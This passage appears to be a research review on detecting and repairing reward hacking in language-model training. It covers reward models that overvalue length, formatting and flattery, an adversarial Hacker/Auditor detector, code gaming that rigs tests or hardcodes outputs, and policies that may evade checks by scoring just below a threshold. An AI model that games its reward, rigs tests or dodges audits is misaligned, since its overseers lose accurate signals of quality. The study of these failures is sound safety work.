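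To guard against false alarms in their deletions, Wang, Du and colleagues also scored every rewrite with the gold score, so a deletion that lowered both scores equally did not count against the feature. They checked the deletion rules by hand as well. A rule for finding text addressed to the grader matched legitimate content in all 20 cases they examined, so without the check it would have produced evidence of a behaviour that never occurred. A check of 10,907 deleted summaries found that none of the deletions had removed the answer.

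### Matched pairs

Rewrites require testers to name a feature in advance, but matched pairs can suggest features they hadn't thought of. To find the 228 pairs mentioned earlier, Wang, Du and colleagues started with the 256 answers a policy had written to one prompt. They looked for two answers whose gold scores differed by at most 0.15 standard deviations but whose reward-model scores differed as much as possible. They also paired answers from before and after reinforcement learning in a similar way. They kept the pairs with the larger reward-model differences and dropped any with an answer shorter than 30 words.

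A language model then listed the features that one answer had and the other lacked, under instructions not to judge which was better. This produced 2,369 descriptions, which the researchers grouped into 25 categories. Structured formatting came up in 36% of pairs, and in 80% of the descriptions that mentioned it, it was in the answer that the reward model favoured.

Matching on gold scores is essential. In a pilot without it, the categories mainly reflected real differences in quality. A reward model should score better answers higher, so those differences are not evidence of surface strategies.

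Matched pairs can suggest surface strategies but can't confirm them, because the answers in a pair can differ in many ways at once. Of the main candidates, concluding summaries looked the most suspicious, since 91% of their descriptions placed them in the favoured answer. But in most cases the deletions described earlier ruled them out as the cause, so they had probably appeared alongside something else that the reward model overvalued. The method also depends on the gold score, because if that score undervalues a feature, the feature will look like a surface strategy.

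### Training or selecting against the scorer

Testers can also optimise against the scorer without a list of candidate strategies. They train a policy on the score, or select its outputs by best-of-n, and read the results. Deriu and colleagues found the parrot strategy this way. They trained and tested on separate sets of conversations, so the strategy had to work on conversations the policy had not seen.

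If a policy trained against the scorer learns to game it, that is stronger evidence of practical risk than a high-scoring probe, because it shows that training can reach the strategy. Someone still has to read the output to recognise that it is bad, since the policy was trained to score highly. If the policy doesn't learn to game the scorer, that is only weak evidence that the scorer is robust, because the policy may have missed a higher-scoring strategy, as Blenderbot sometimes did. Repeated runs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

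*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model to guide a search for its own mistakes, which are answers that clearly belong to the good or the bad class but get the wrong score. The paper argues that general methods of altering text are poorly suited to this search because each reward model makes different mistakes.

### Following a gold score as pressure rises

Reading outputs can reveal a strategy, but testers need a gold score to measure when optimisation stops improving quality. They compare the scorer's ratings with the gold score on outputs for the same prompts, at regular points during training or as n grows in best-of-n. If the scorer's average keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls, the policy is overoptimising, though the curves don't show which strategy is responsible.

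Frequent measurement can make a score seem to fall when it hasn't. Wang, Du and colleagues measured both scores on 500 prompts every 10 training steps. Among that many noisy readings, the highest is usually partly luck, so a later reading will look like a decline. In simulations with no real decline, scores at the end of training averaged 0.09 standard deviations below the highest reading. Smoothing the curve reduced this gap to 0.02. Developers who stop training at the first small dip may be reacting to noise.

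A language model that serves as the gold score needs checks too. The same researchers showed two judges each pair of answers in both orders. In 15% of pairs for one judge and 17% for the other, the answer in the same position won both times, so the order had decided those verdicts. Testing both orders reveals this bias but not a preference for length or confident wording. The gold score also has to be kept out of training. Once a policy trains on it, a rising gold score may only show that the policy has learned to exploit it too.

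### Checking the outputs for habits

Checks on outputs, such as counts of repeated phrases (n-grams), identical replies, common openings and words copied from the user, take little enough compute to run throughout training. A sharp rise in one of these counts shows that the policy's habits have changed, but not that the scorer caused the change or that the new habit is harmful. For example, a tutor may start repeating students more often because the classroom is noisy and repetition helps. Evaluators can rewrite replies to remove the habit, then compare the scores and human ratings of both versions to see whether it affects the score, quality or both.

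*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) automates tests for reward hacking in agents that play games or control simulated robots. One detector learns which three-action sequences are common in normal behaviour and flags an episode if its actions are much less predictable than usual. Another flags when the training reward stops correlating with a measure of the true objective. These tests are only an analogy for text, where a degenerate policy often becomes more predictable, so a detector that flags only surprising sequences would miss a chatbot that gives everyone the same reply.

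Together, the six detectors reached a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The researchers chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

Precision also depends on how common reward hacking is. If 10% of the episodes involved hacking, the reported figures would imply that the detectors wrongly flag about 2.5% of normal episodes. If only 1% involved hacking and the detectors worked equally well, about three in four alarms would be false.

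## Do the tests work on strategies and scorers they were not built for?

Developers build each test around a particular strategy, scorer, kind of conversation and set of sample outputs, but often rely on it more widely. Any of these four can change between building a test and using it, and a test that still works after one change may fail after another.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The strategy | Developers use a detector trained on padded answers to look for flattery |
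| The scorer | Developers check a new reward model only for the habits that an old one rewarded |
| The setting | A tutoring company uses a check built on classroom speech in written sessions |
| The pressure | Testers probe a policy before training and rely on the result afterwards |

### A new strategy

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on one kind of exploit and tested them on others. The exploits were sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which a model rigs the tests for a program or hardcodes the expected outputs.

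The method trains two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a policy that learns to earn high rewards without being caught. The Auditor is a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. It takes as input the reward model's activations rather than the text. These are the few thousand numbers from which the reward model calculates its score, and they can be very different for two answers with the same score.

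The Auditor needs examples of good answers and of exploits. The good ones are preferred answers from the preference data, which the researchers also check against a measure specific to the task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers may really be good, so the researchers filter them with this score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the Hacker's scoring lead over the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the Hacker has no lead. C compares two directions in the activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 when the directions match. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, because the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way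 as the preferred answer does. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the Hacker's answer is probably an exploit.

The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor flags an answer as a likely exploit, which pushes it towards exploits the Auditor misses. The Auditor then trains on these exploits, along with stored older ones so that it can still detect them.

The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Guessing would give 0.5.

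| Training and test exploits | AUC |
|---|---|
| The same kind | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Length and sycophancy, in either direction | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Code gaming and either of the others, in either direction | 0.55 to 0.62 |

An Auditor trained on length found sycophancy almost as well as one trained on sycophancy, and vice versa. Detection was only a little better than guessing when an Auditor was trained on code gaming and tested on the others, or the reverse.

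Beigi and colleagues attribute this to shared representations. In the reward model's activations, length and sycophancy exploits lie close together, and code gaming forms a separate cluster. But sycophantic and padded answers are also both conversational prose, while code gaming involves programs, so an Auditor may just work better on text like its training data. The exploits could also overlap. If the Hacker's flattering answers were long, an Auditor could find them by their length.

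That overlap is not inevitable. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. But unlike the Hacker, those models had not been trained to exploit a particular reward model.

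Beigi and colleagues ruled out one simple shortcut, that the Auditor had only learned to measure C. They built a test set in which genuine answers had low values of C and exploits had high ones, and the average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. But this test doesn't separate the effects of shared representations from those of shared data. To do that, researchers would need to train the reward models on unrelated data and compare answers of equal length.

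Code gaming spread most readily to sycophancy, even though the Auditor trained on code gaming was poor at detecting sycophancy. Training the Hacker on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7% without any direct reward for sycophancy. Training it on length raised the rate only to 41.8%.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found less consistent transfer with detectors that read the text. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on five of the six sources of reward hacking examples and tested it on the sixth, with each source held out in turn. Fine-tuning raised the average AUC from 0.859 to 0.895. It raised the AUC on one source from 0.745 to 0.984, but lowered it on School of Reward Hacks from 0.869 to 0.729. The prompts in School of Reward Hacks state a measure that the model can exploit, so it is one of the closest sources to the surface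 strategies in earlier sections.

Scores fell further when the format changed. A detector trained on multiple-choice examples reached an AUC of 0.999 on new multiple-choice examples but 0.492 on free text, where the same model had scored 0.783 before fine-tuning. Training on free text lowered the multiple-choice result from 0.587 to 0.445. All the sycophancy examples were multiple-choice, so the strategies changed along with the format, and the experiment doesn't show which change caused the failure.

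Automated judges face the same problem, since *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found many other short inputs that judges wrongly accept. The judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained on unfinished solutions performed fairly well on these inputs, although none had been in its training data. Its average false-positive rate was 1.00% on inputs associated with other model families and about 3.8% on those associated with its own family, Qwen. On one dataset the Qwen rate was 6.7%. These rates are still well above the 0.1% average on the original ten inputs, and because they are averages, they don't show the rate for the single most successful input.

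### A new scorer

A list of strategies for one reward model records the features that model was found to overvalue. Another model may give those features little weight and overvalue something not on the list. For instance, a developer who tested the Llama reward model described earlier only for the features the Qwen model overvalues could approve it without discovering that policies trained on it learn to leave factual questions unanswered.

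Leaving out a needed test is worse than including an unnecessary one. Testing for a habit that the new model doesn't reward wastes a little computing time, but a habit that it does reward can spread throughout training if nobody tests for it.

Some knowledge transfers between closely related models. *SteerRM* (2026) identified internal features linked to text formatting in one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, then suppressed the same features in five other reward models from that family. All five became better at choosing the correct answer when the incorrect one had richer formatting, by 14.2 percentage points in one model and 28.4 in another. But accuracy on easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the richer formatting, fell more than it did when the features came from the model being corrected. The paper explains that the models share these features but give them different weights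 in the score. A tester can therefore reuse features found in one model but needs to measure again how much they affect the score in a related model.

Transfer between families looks weaker. Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated which training examples to emphasise in order to make a Gemma 2 reward model with 9 billion parameters less sensitive to style. They then used the same weights to train other models. On comparisons where style favoured the incorrect answer, the gains were:

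| Model | Weights borrowed from Gemma 2 9B, two versions | *SteerRM*'s method, using the model's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 and 8.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 and 1.9 points | 9.2 points |

The right-hand column shows that the Llama model's preference for style could be reduced, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small gain from the borrowed weights. All the models in the middle column trained on the same preference data, apart from the weights. This suggests that the base model affects which examples teach a bias, though one Llama model can't establish a general rule.

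Even a complete list of visible habits might miss stylistic differences between language models that affect reward. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of ten language models' writing and compared this with its reward. Every reward model they tested had weak but statistically significant preferences for or against particular models' styles. The same strategy could therefore score differently depending on which language model wrote the probe, so testers should have the policy they plan to train write some of the probes.

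None of these studies compiled a full list of strategies on one reward model and then checked how many of the habits learned under another were on that list. That experiment would directly show how useful a list is for a reward model it wasn't built on.

### A new setting

A test can also fail when the strategy and the scorer stay the same but the conversation changes. Suppose a developer finds many empty repetitions in transcripts of spoken lessons and writes a check that flags any reply with a word overlap of at least 0.8. A tutoring company then applies the check to written sessions, where a student adding two fractions types, "I added the tops and the bottoms."

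| Tutor's reply | Overlap | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| You added the tops and the bottoms. | 1 | Yes |
| So you added the numerators, the tops, and the denominators, the bottoms. What would that give you for 1/2 + 1/2? | 1 | Yes |
| Combining the upper and lower figures was your approach. | 0 | No |

The middle reply is good revoicing. It introduces the mathematical terms and asks a question that exposes the mistake, because the student's method gives 2/4, which is no more than one of the halves. The check still flags both this reply and the bare copy, but passes an empty paraphrase.

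The check could make the same mistakes in a classroom, but they may be more common in written tutoring. There, the student's words stay on the screen, so a tutor has less reason to repeat them except to work on them. Suppose 60% of the flagged replies in the classroom are empty repetition, but only 20% of those in tutoring are. With the same check and threshold, 80% of the flags in tutoring would be wrong, compared with 40% in the classroom.

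The 2021 finding that overlap had no detectable relationship with tutoring outcomes is inconclusive, because the effects of useful and empty repetition could have cancelled each other out. Nobody appears to have applied a classroom repetition check to written tutoring and asked teachers to rate the replies it flagged.

Research on praise gives more direct evidence that the same words can deserve different verdicts. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimate how much praise a situation warrants and subtract it from the praise in the reply:

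excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

The amount of praise a user deserves rises with the quality of their contribution and falls with their expected ability. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who gives the same answer. A check that only counts compliments would score the same praise equally in both cases.

The researchers tested their formula on examples they had labeled for excessive praise but had not used to fit it. The formula reached an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.763 for existing measures of social sycophancy and 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. Some of this advantage probably comes from fitting the formula to labels by the same people. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, agreed only moderately with the researchers (average kappa 0.454) and somewhat better with each other (0.581),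 so teachers using the formula might need to refit it to their own standards.

The accuracy of detectors of more serious exploits also varies by setting. Quan and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as detectors, without fine-tuning. The four strongest with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of models using tools than on the other sources. These records also differed from the other sources in their tasks and in how people had labelled them, so length and tool use may not fully explain the gap.

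### When signs of listening count as sycophancy

False alarms matter most when the behaviour that triggers them is valuable. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studies this with conversational receptiveness, which means showing a willingness to engage with a view one doesn't share. Receptive speakers acknowledge the other person's perspective, hedge their claims and point out common ground, but they can still disagree. "I can see you were exhausted, but I think cancelling was wrong" is more receptive than "You were wrong to cancel", though both give the same verdict.

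The researchers used Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly, and the top-ranked comment said that they had. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote these comments to be more receptive. The researchers scored both versions with four existing indicators of social sycophancy: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. The rewritten comments scored substantially higher, although 97.9% of them kept the original verdict.

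The team then ran a preregistered experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. Each of 200 online participants judged five posts from a pool of 100. The original reply came from a person for half of the posts and from a language model for the other half. Participants first said whether they thought the poster was in the wrong, then saw the original and rewritten replies side by side in random order.

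| Outcome | Human originals | Model originals |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality rating from the rewrite, seven-point scale | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Which author the participant would ask for advice | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The last two rows use a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite). All six results favour the rewrites, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. The rewrites were almost the same length as the originals on average, so length can't explain the preference. Sympathy with the poster can't explain it either, because participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred the rewritten human comments slightly more strongly, with a gain of 1.66 points in quality.

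The effect for model replies may be small because the originals were already receptive, at 1.4 standard deviations above the human comments. The difference could also mean that part of the larger effect for human comments came from better writing, since GPT-5.6 Terra may have improved blunt Reddit comments in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that the rewrites may differ in fluency. They also chose only posts where the rewrite had raised receptiveness by at least one standard deviation, so smaller changes might matter less. Participants predicted how someone else would react, so the study didn't measure whether people who had behaved badly were more likely to accept criticism in this form.

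Still, the experiment is good evidence that a reply can score high on these indicators without being harmful. A developer who penalised the indicators could end up with a model that gives the same verdicts in a way people like less.

The indicators also have some value. Isley and colleagues also measured deference by presenting each conflict both from the user's point of view and as a neutral third-person account. Their score is 0.5 if the change makes no difference on average and higher if the model assigns the user less blame when the user is asking. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model reached its verdict first and then revised the wording, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations, but the deference score reached only 0.48. Receptive language can accompany real deference, as repetition can accompany empty teaching, and testing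 the verdict can distinguish cases that counting surface markers can't.

### Stronger pressure

A tester who samples from an untrained policy can miss a habit because it is still too rare. If a habit appears once in 100,000 replies, a tester who examines 10,000 replies has a 90% chance of finding no examples. Yet by the formula in the first section, a bonus of 2.77 points would make the habit appear in about 91% of replies at τ = 0.2. A habit can also be common before training but start to raise the score only later, as formatting did for the Qwen policy, which is why best-of-n on the starting model missed it.

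The timing of reward exploitation depends on the strategy. When Beigi and colleagues trained policies without the Auditor, code gaming caused an early and abrupt collapse in true performance. When policies exploited length, true performance peaked early and then declined gradually. Sycophancy appeared only after prolonged training, so an audit early in that run would probably have found nothing wrong. By the end, answers with both high rewards and signs of exploitation made up 26% of outputs for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code gaming.

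A detector can remain somewhat useful when a policy is trained against it. Beigi and colleagues froze the trained Auditor and multiplied each reward by the Auditor's estimate that the answer was genuine, raised to a power. With a power of 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy was 34.1% before training, 67.6% after ordinary training and 36.4% after training with the Auditor. The test used a separate set of questions, so the policy had not merely learned to satisfy the Auditor. But the Auditor had already trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it, and a detector without that preparation might fail sooner.

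*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that, after a reward model is repaired, no score calculated only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias to another feature or removes something useful. This is true even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

This is because the outcome also depends on the policy developers plan to train. Suppose a reward model favours long, confident answers, and a repair removes the bonus for length. If one policy's long and short answers are equally confident, training on the repaired model will produce shorter answers without making them more confident. If another policy hedges mainly in its longer answers, shortening them will also remove the hedges. The repaired reward model gets the same test result in both cases, because the test set contains neither policy's trained outputs.

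The paper also rechecked a published method for removing length bias. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But this figure pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. When the researchers used the corrected models for best-of-n on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

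The paper surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the repair had replaced one bias with another. To collect that evidence, researchers would need to optimise a policy against the reward model both before and after the repair, then compare the true quality of the outputs and the other features that might have changed. Even then, they could rule out substitution only for the features they measured.

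## What happens when a known strategy is penalised?

When a test shows that a scorer overrates a surface strategy, developers can subtract points for using the strategy or retrain the scorer. Either change may stop the policy from using it, but the answers improve only if the policy doesn't switch to something just as bad and the strategy wasn't doing some good.

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies the possible results by comparing a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the repaired scores:

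| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The label "substitution" applies to any change in another feature, even a decrease, so it also covers cases where no new habit has developed. Developers need to know the direction and size of each change as well as the label.

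None of the 30 works in the paper's survey reports enough to rule out substitution. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared in the paper's own re-tests. Twelve others report better outputs after training or selection but don't report what happened to other surface features. The remaining 13 don't measure the quality of outputs after training or selection.

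### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

The paper's main experiment penalises only length. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, using this reward:

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

The experiment compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four 600-step runs at each value, and measured several things that the penalty did not target.

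| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | No change | No change |
| Switching to an answer the user prefers | No significant change | No significant change |

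Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the repair a success.

The researchers attribute the result to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' tendency to score confident wording higher. But a policy could drop hedges just to shorten its answers, even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. The experiment also doesn't show that confidence caused the errors. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and a policy trained to be brief may do less reasoning before it answers.

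### When other features stay the same

The paper's proof uses a simple model that gives an exact condition for substitution. Suppose a score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and these features are jointly normally distributed in the starting policy's answers. Developers train with a KL penalty of strength τ. Compared with training on the full score, removing length from it changes the averages as follows:

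change in length = −1/τ

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence)/τ

change in quality = −cov(length, quality)/τ

The covariances describe the starting policy's answers. In the earlier example, the policy hedges mainly in long answers, so its longer answers are less confident. If the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5, removing length from the score raises confidence by 0.5 at τ = 1. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence doesn't change. Quality then rises if the longer answers were worse and falls if they were better.

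Real features won't fit this model exactly, but developers can measure the correlations in a sample of their own policy's answers before training. They can also estimate the effect of a repair by reweighting that sample with the formula for the ideal policy, once with the old scores and once with the new. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

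Penalising one trait doesn't always visibly change another that correlates with it. In the training experiment, sycophancy did not increase significantly under a length penalty. An increase might have been expected because answers that sided with the user were shorter in the Reddit conflicts described earlier, but the experiment used a different model and a different test of sycophancy.

A repair can also change training by shrinking the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but affects training like doubling τ. The policy then drifts less from its starting point, whether or not the scorer recognises quality any better.

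### Reweighting the training data

Instead of adding a penalty, developers can change what the reward model learns from. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this for the Gemma reward model described earlier, which favoured long, formatted answers. Their method, called patterning, gives each of 74,508 training pairs its own weight:

1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of it that stay close to the original and still fit the training data.
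3. For each version, measure the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench, whose comparisons are easy when the correct answer has the richer style, normal when the styles match and hard when the incorrect answer has the richer style.
4. Calculate how each pair's loss varies with each benchmark loss across the versions. If the versions that fit a pair well also do well on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy.
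5. Choose a target for the benchmark losses, calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should reach it, and retrain.

The quantity in step 4 is the susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training pair:

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

The researchers aimed to raise the loss on easy comparisons by 2 units, lower it on normal ones by 1 and lower it on hard ones by 2. Raising the easy loss makes sense because the model gets some easy comparisons right only through its preference for style. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

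For comparison, they built a cruder correction that set the weights using only the difference in word count. The table gives accuracy in percent from one run of each method. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length-only correction | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

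Patterning gained 12.3 points on hard comparisons and lost 13.6 on easy ones. Averages over five runs were similar. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy comparisons and rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard ones. The gap shrank by more than half, so style influenced the model less. But accuracy didn't improve when the styles matched, so the model had not become better at recognising correct answers.

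The length-only correction reversed the bias. The model trained with it did much better when the incorrect answer was longer or more heavily formatted than when the correct answer was. Under the correction's formula, a pair's weight becomes negative once the chosen answer's lead in word count is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. A negative weight swaps the pair's labels, which trains the model to prefer the answer that originally lost. The researchers didn't tune this correction, and a gentler version might do better.

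Patterning also reduced accuracy where length was a sign of quality. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the easy comparisons for these requests, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

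A more detailed target, with separate losses for each kind of task, almost eliminated that side effect. But its gain on hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points, and it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, while the simpler target lost 1.4. The simpler target raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

These results may overstate the benefit because the researchers used RM-Bench both to supply the target and to measure the improvement. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. They did not train a policy on the repaired reward model, so the study doesn't show whether a policy would write better answers or find another strategy. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours, though the same weights also worked on a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

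### Length penalties, ensembles and gold checks

Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies under several interventions, using the Qwen policy and reward model from their rent-seeking experiment. Two Gemma judges compared each final policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 prompts. The capture index is the share of the reward gain that the gold score doesn't support.

| Intervention | Answers checked | Judged win rate | Capture index | Tokens per answer |
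|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.666 | 0.41 | 424 |
| Length penalty | 0% | 0.604 | 0.60 | 152 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | 0.614 | 0.22 | 728 |
| Random checks, fine of 50 | 2% | 0.672 | 0.20 | 479 |
| Random checks, fine of 20 | 5% | 0.709 | 0.21 | 416 |
| Random checks, fine of 5 | 20% | 0.714 | 0.11 | 504 |
| Targeted checks, fine of 20 | 8.2% | 0.731 | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 0.757 | −0.26 | 525 |

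Every policy beat the starting one, but the length penalty and the two-model ensemble did worse than no intervention. The researchers had set the length penalty in 150-step trials so that answers would stay close to their original length of about 240 tokens. Over 600 steps, answers shrank to 152 tokens. The policy's gold score rose less than it did without the penalty, and a larger share of its reward gain was unsupported. For Qwen policies, the gold score rises slightly with length, so the penalty probably removed some useful content. The study doesn't report which other habits changed, so the worse result could be due to overcorrection or substitution.

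The ensemble gave each answer the lower of its scores from the Qwen and Llama reward models, so a strategy had to score well on both. The capture index fell and the gold score ended slightly higher than without an intervention, but the judges considered the answers worse. The answers also became much longer, as they did when the Qwen policy trained on the Llama reward model alone. The policy may have found a habit that both reward models score highly. The result is uncertain because it comes from only two runs, which differed noticeably. A simple preference among the judges for longer or shorter answers can't explain both failures, because one policy wrote much less than the policy trained without an intervention and the other wrote much more.

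The random checks bring the gold score into training for a small share of answers. An unchecked answer receives its reward-model score. A checked answer receives:

reward = gold score − fine × max(0, rent − tolerance)

Rent is again the reward-model score minus the gold score, and the tolerance is the 90th percentile of rent in the starting policy's answers. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and an answer has a reward-model score of 3 and a gold score of 1. Its rent is 2, which is 1 above the tolerance, so if the answer is checked and the fine is 5, its reward is −4.

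Because the gold score is part of the reward in these runs, a better gold score or capture index no longer proves that quality improved. The checks with a penalty of 50 halved the capture index, but quality barely improved according to the judges. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the judges.

### Frequent mild checks and rare severe ones

Across the three random-check conditions, the judged win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the probability of a check (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). The expected fine was the same in all three, since 2% × 50, 5% × 20 and 20% × 5 all equal 1, so they should have deterred equally well under the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment.

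Training compares the rewards of eight answers to each prompt, which helps explain this result. The chance that none of the eight is checked is 85% at a 2% check rate and 17% at a 20% rate. When none is checked, the comparison depends entirely on the reward model. When an answer receives a severe penalty, that penalty can dominate the update. The most negative reward relative to the other answers was −28.7 with the rarest checks, −7.5 with the most frequent and −1.3 with none.

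Frequent checks also replace more reward-model scores with gold scores, which could improve training without any deterrence. To test this, Wang, Du and colleagues checked 5% of answers without fining any. The win rate was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for no checks and 0.709 for checks with fines, so the fines accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement at that rate. They did not run this test at a 20% check rate, where gold scores replace four times as many reward-model scores.

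Most of the improvement came from raising the rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% added only 0.005 to the win rate and took about 46,000 more checks per run of 307,200 answers.

### Answers just below a threshold

The targeted checks covered every answer whose score from the Qwen reward model exceeded its score from the Llama reward model by more than a fixed threshold. That threshold would have selected 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the two models' scores diverged further as training went on, so the system ended up checking 8.2%.

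Targeted checks had the highest win rate among the partial checks, but the interval for their 0.023 lead over random checks at 5% includes zero (−0.010 to 0.053). Random checks raised the win rate slightly more per thousand checks, by 0.0028 compared with 0.0026 for targeted checks, and their cost is predictable.

A fixed threshold on disagreement scores gives the policy another way to raise its reward, because an answer that scores just below the threshold keeps its full reward-model score. Tax economists look for similar behaviour by counting how many people report incomes just below a cutoff. Wang, Du and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of disagreement scores, leaving out a narrow window just below the threshold, and compared the curve with the actual number of answers in that window.

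The window contained 3.7% more answers than the curve predicted with targeted checks, and 0.1% more with random checks, which have no threshold to avoid. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is only weak evidence of avoidance, because its interval (−0.2 to 7.6) includes zero. The policy was clearly not avoiding checks on a large scale, since the share of answers checked went up.

### Subtracting word overlap from an uptake score

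The obvious repair for an uptake scorer that overrates repetition is to subtract a multiple of word overlap:

adjusted score = learned score − k × overlap

The next table applies this to the made-up scores from the earlier illustration, with the replies listed in the expert's order. The two replies containing the copied sentence have an overlap of 1, and the other two have 0.

| Teacher's reply | Original score | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 |
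|---|---|---|---|
| Probing question | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Copy plus question | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Verbatim copy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Homework reminder | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Any value of k between 0.39 and 0.85 puts the four replies in the expert's order. The copy alone no longer beats the probing question, so a policy choosing between them gains nothing by copying. But the copy with a question still scores only 0.04 more than the copy alone. Subtracting overlap can't widen this gap, because both replies lose the same amount.

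Also, no single value of k suits every reply. In the illustration, adding the copied sentence to the homework reminder raised its score from 0.05 to 0.85. At k = 0.5, the reminder with the copied sentence still scores 0.35, so copying still helps. The question "Why does that happen?" scores 0.50 by itself and 0.44 with the student's sentence in front of it. The subtraction therefore penalises a teacher who repeats a quiet remark so that the whole class can hear it and then asks about it.

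The damage could be large on real lessons. In the 2021 study, the uptake classifier's scores correlated at 0.540 with the expert ratings, and overlap correlated at 0.523. Suppose the two measures correlate with each other at 0.7. Treating these as ordinary correlations and removing everything in the classifier's score that overlap predicts leaves a score whose correlation with the experts is:

(0.540 − 0.7 × 0.523) / √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.24

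That loss would make the adjusted score a poor choice for giving teachers feedback. It might be acceptable for training a tutoring model, because overlap is a weak sign of quality once the model can copy freely. Subtracting overlap would probably also do less harm in written tutoring, where overlap had no detectable relationship with outcomes.

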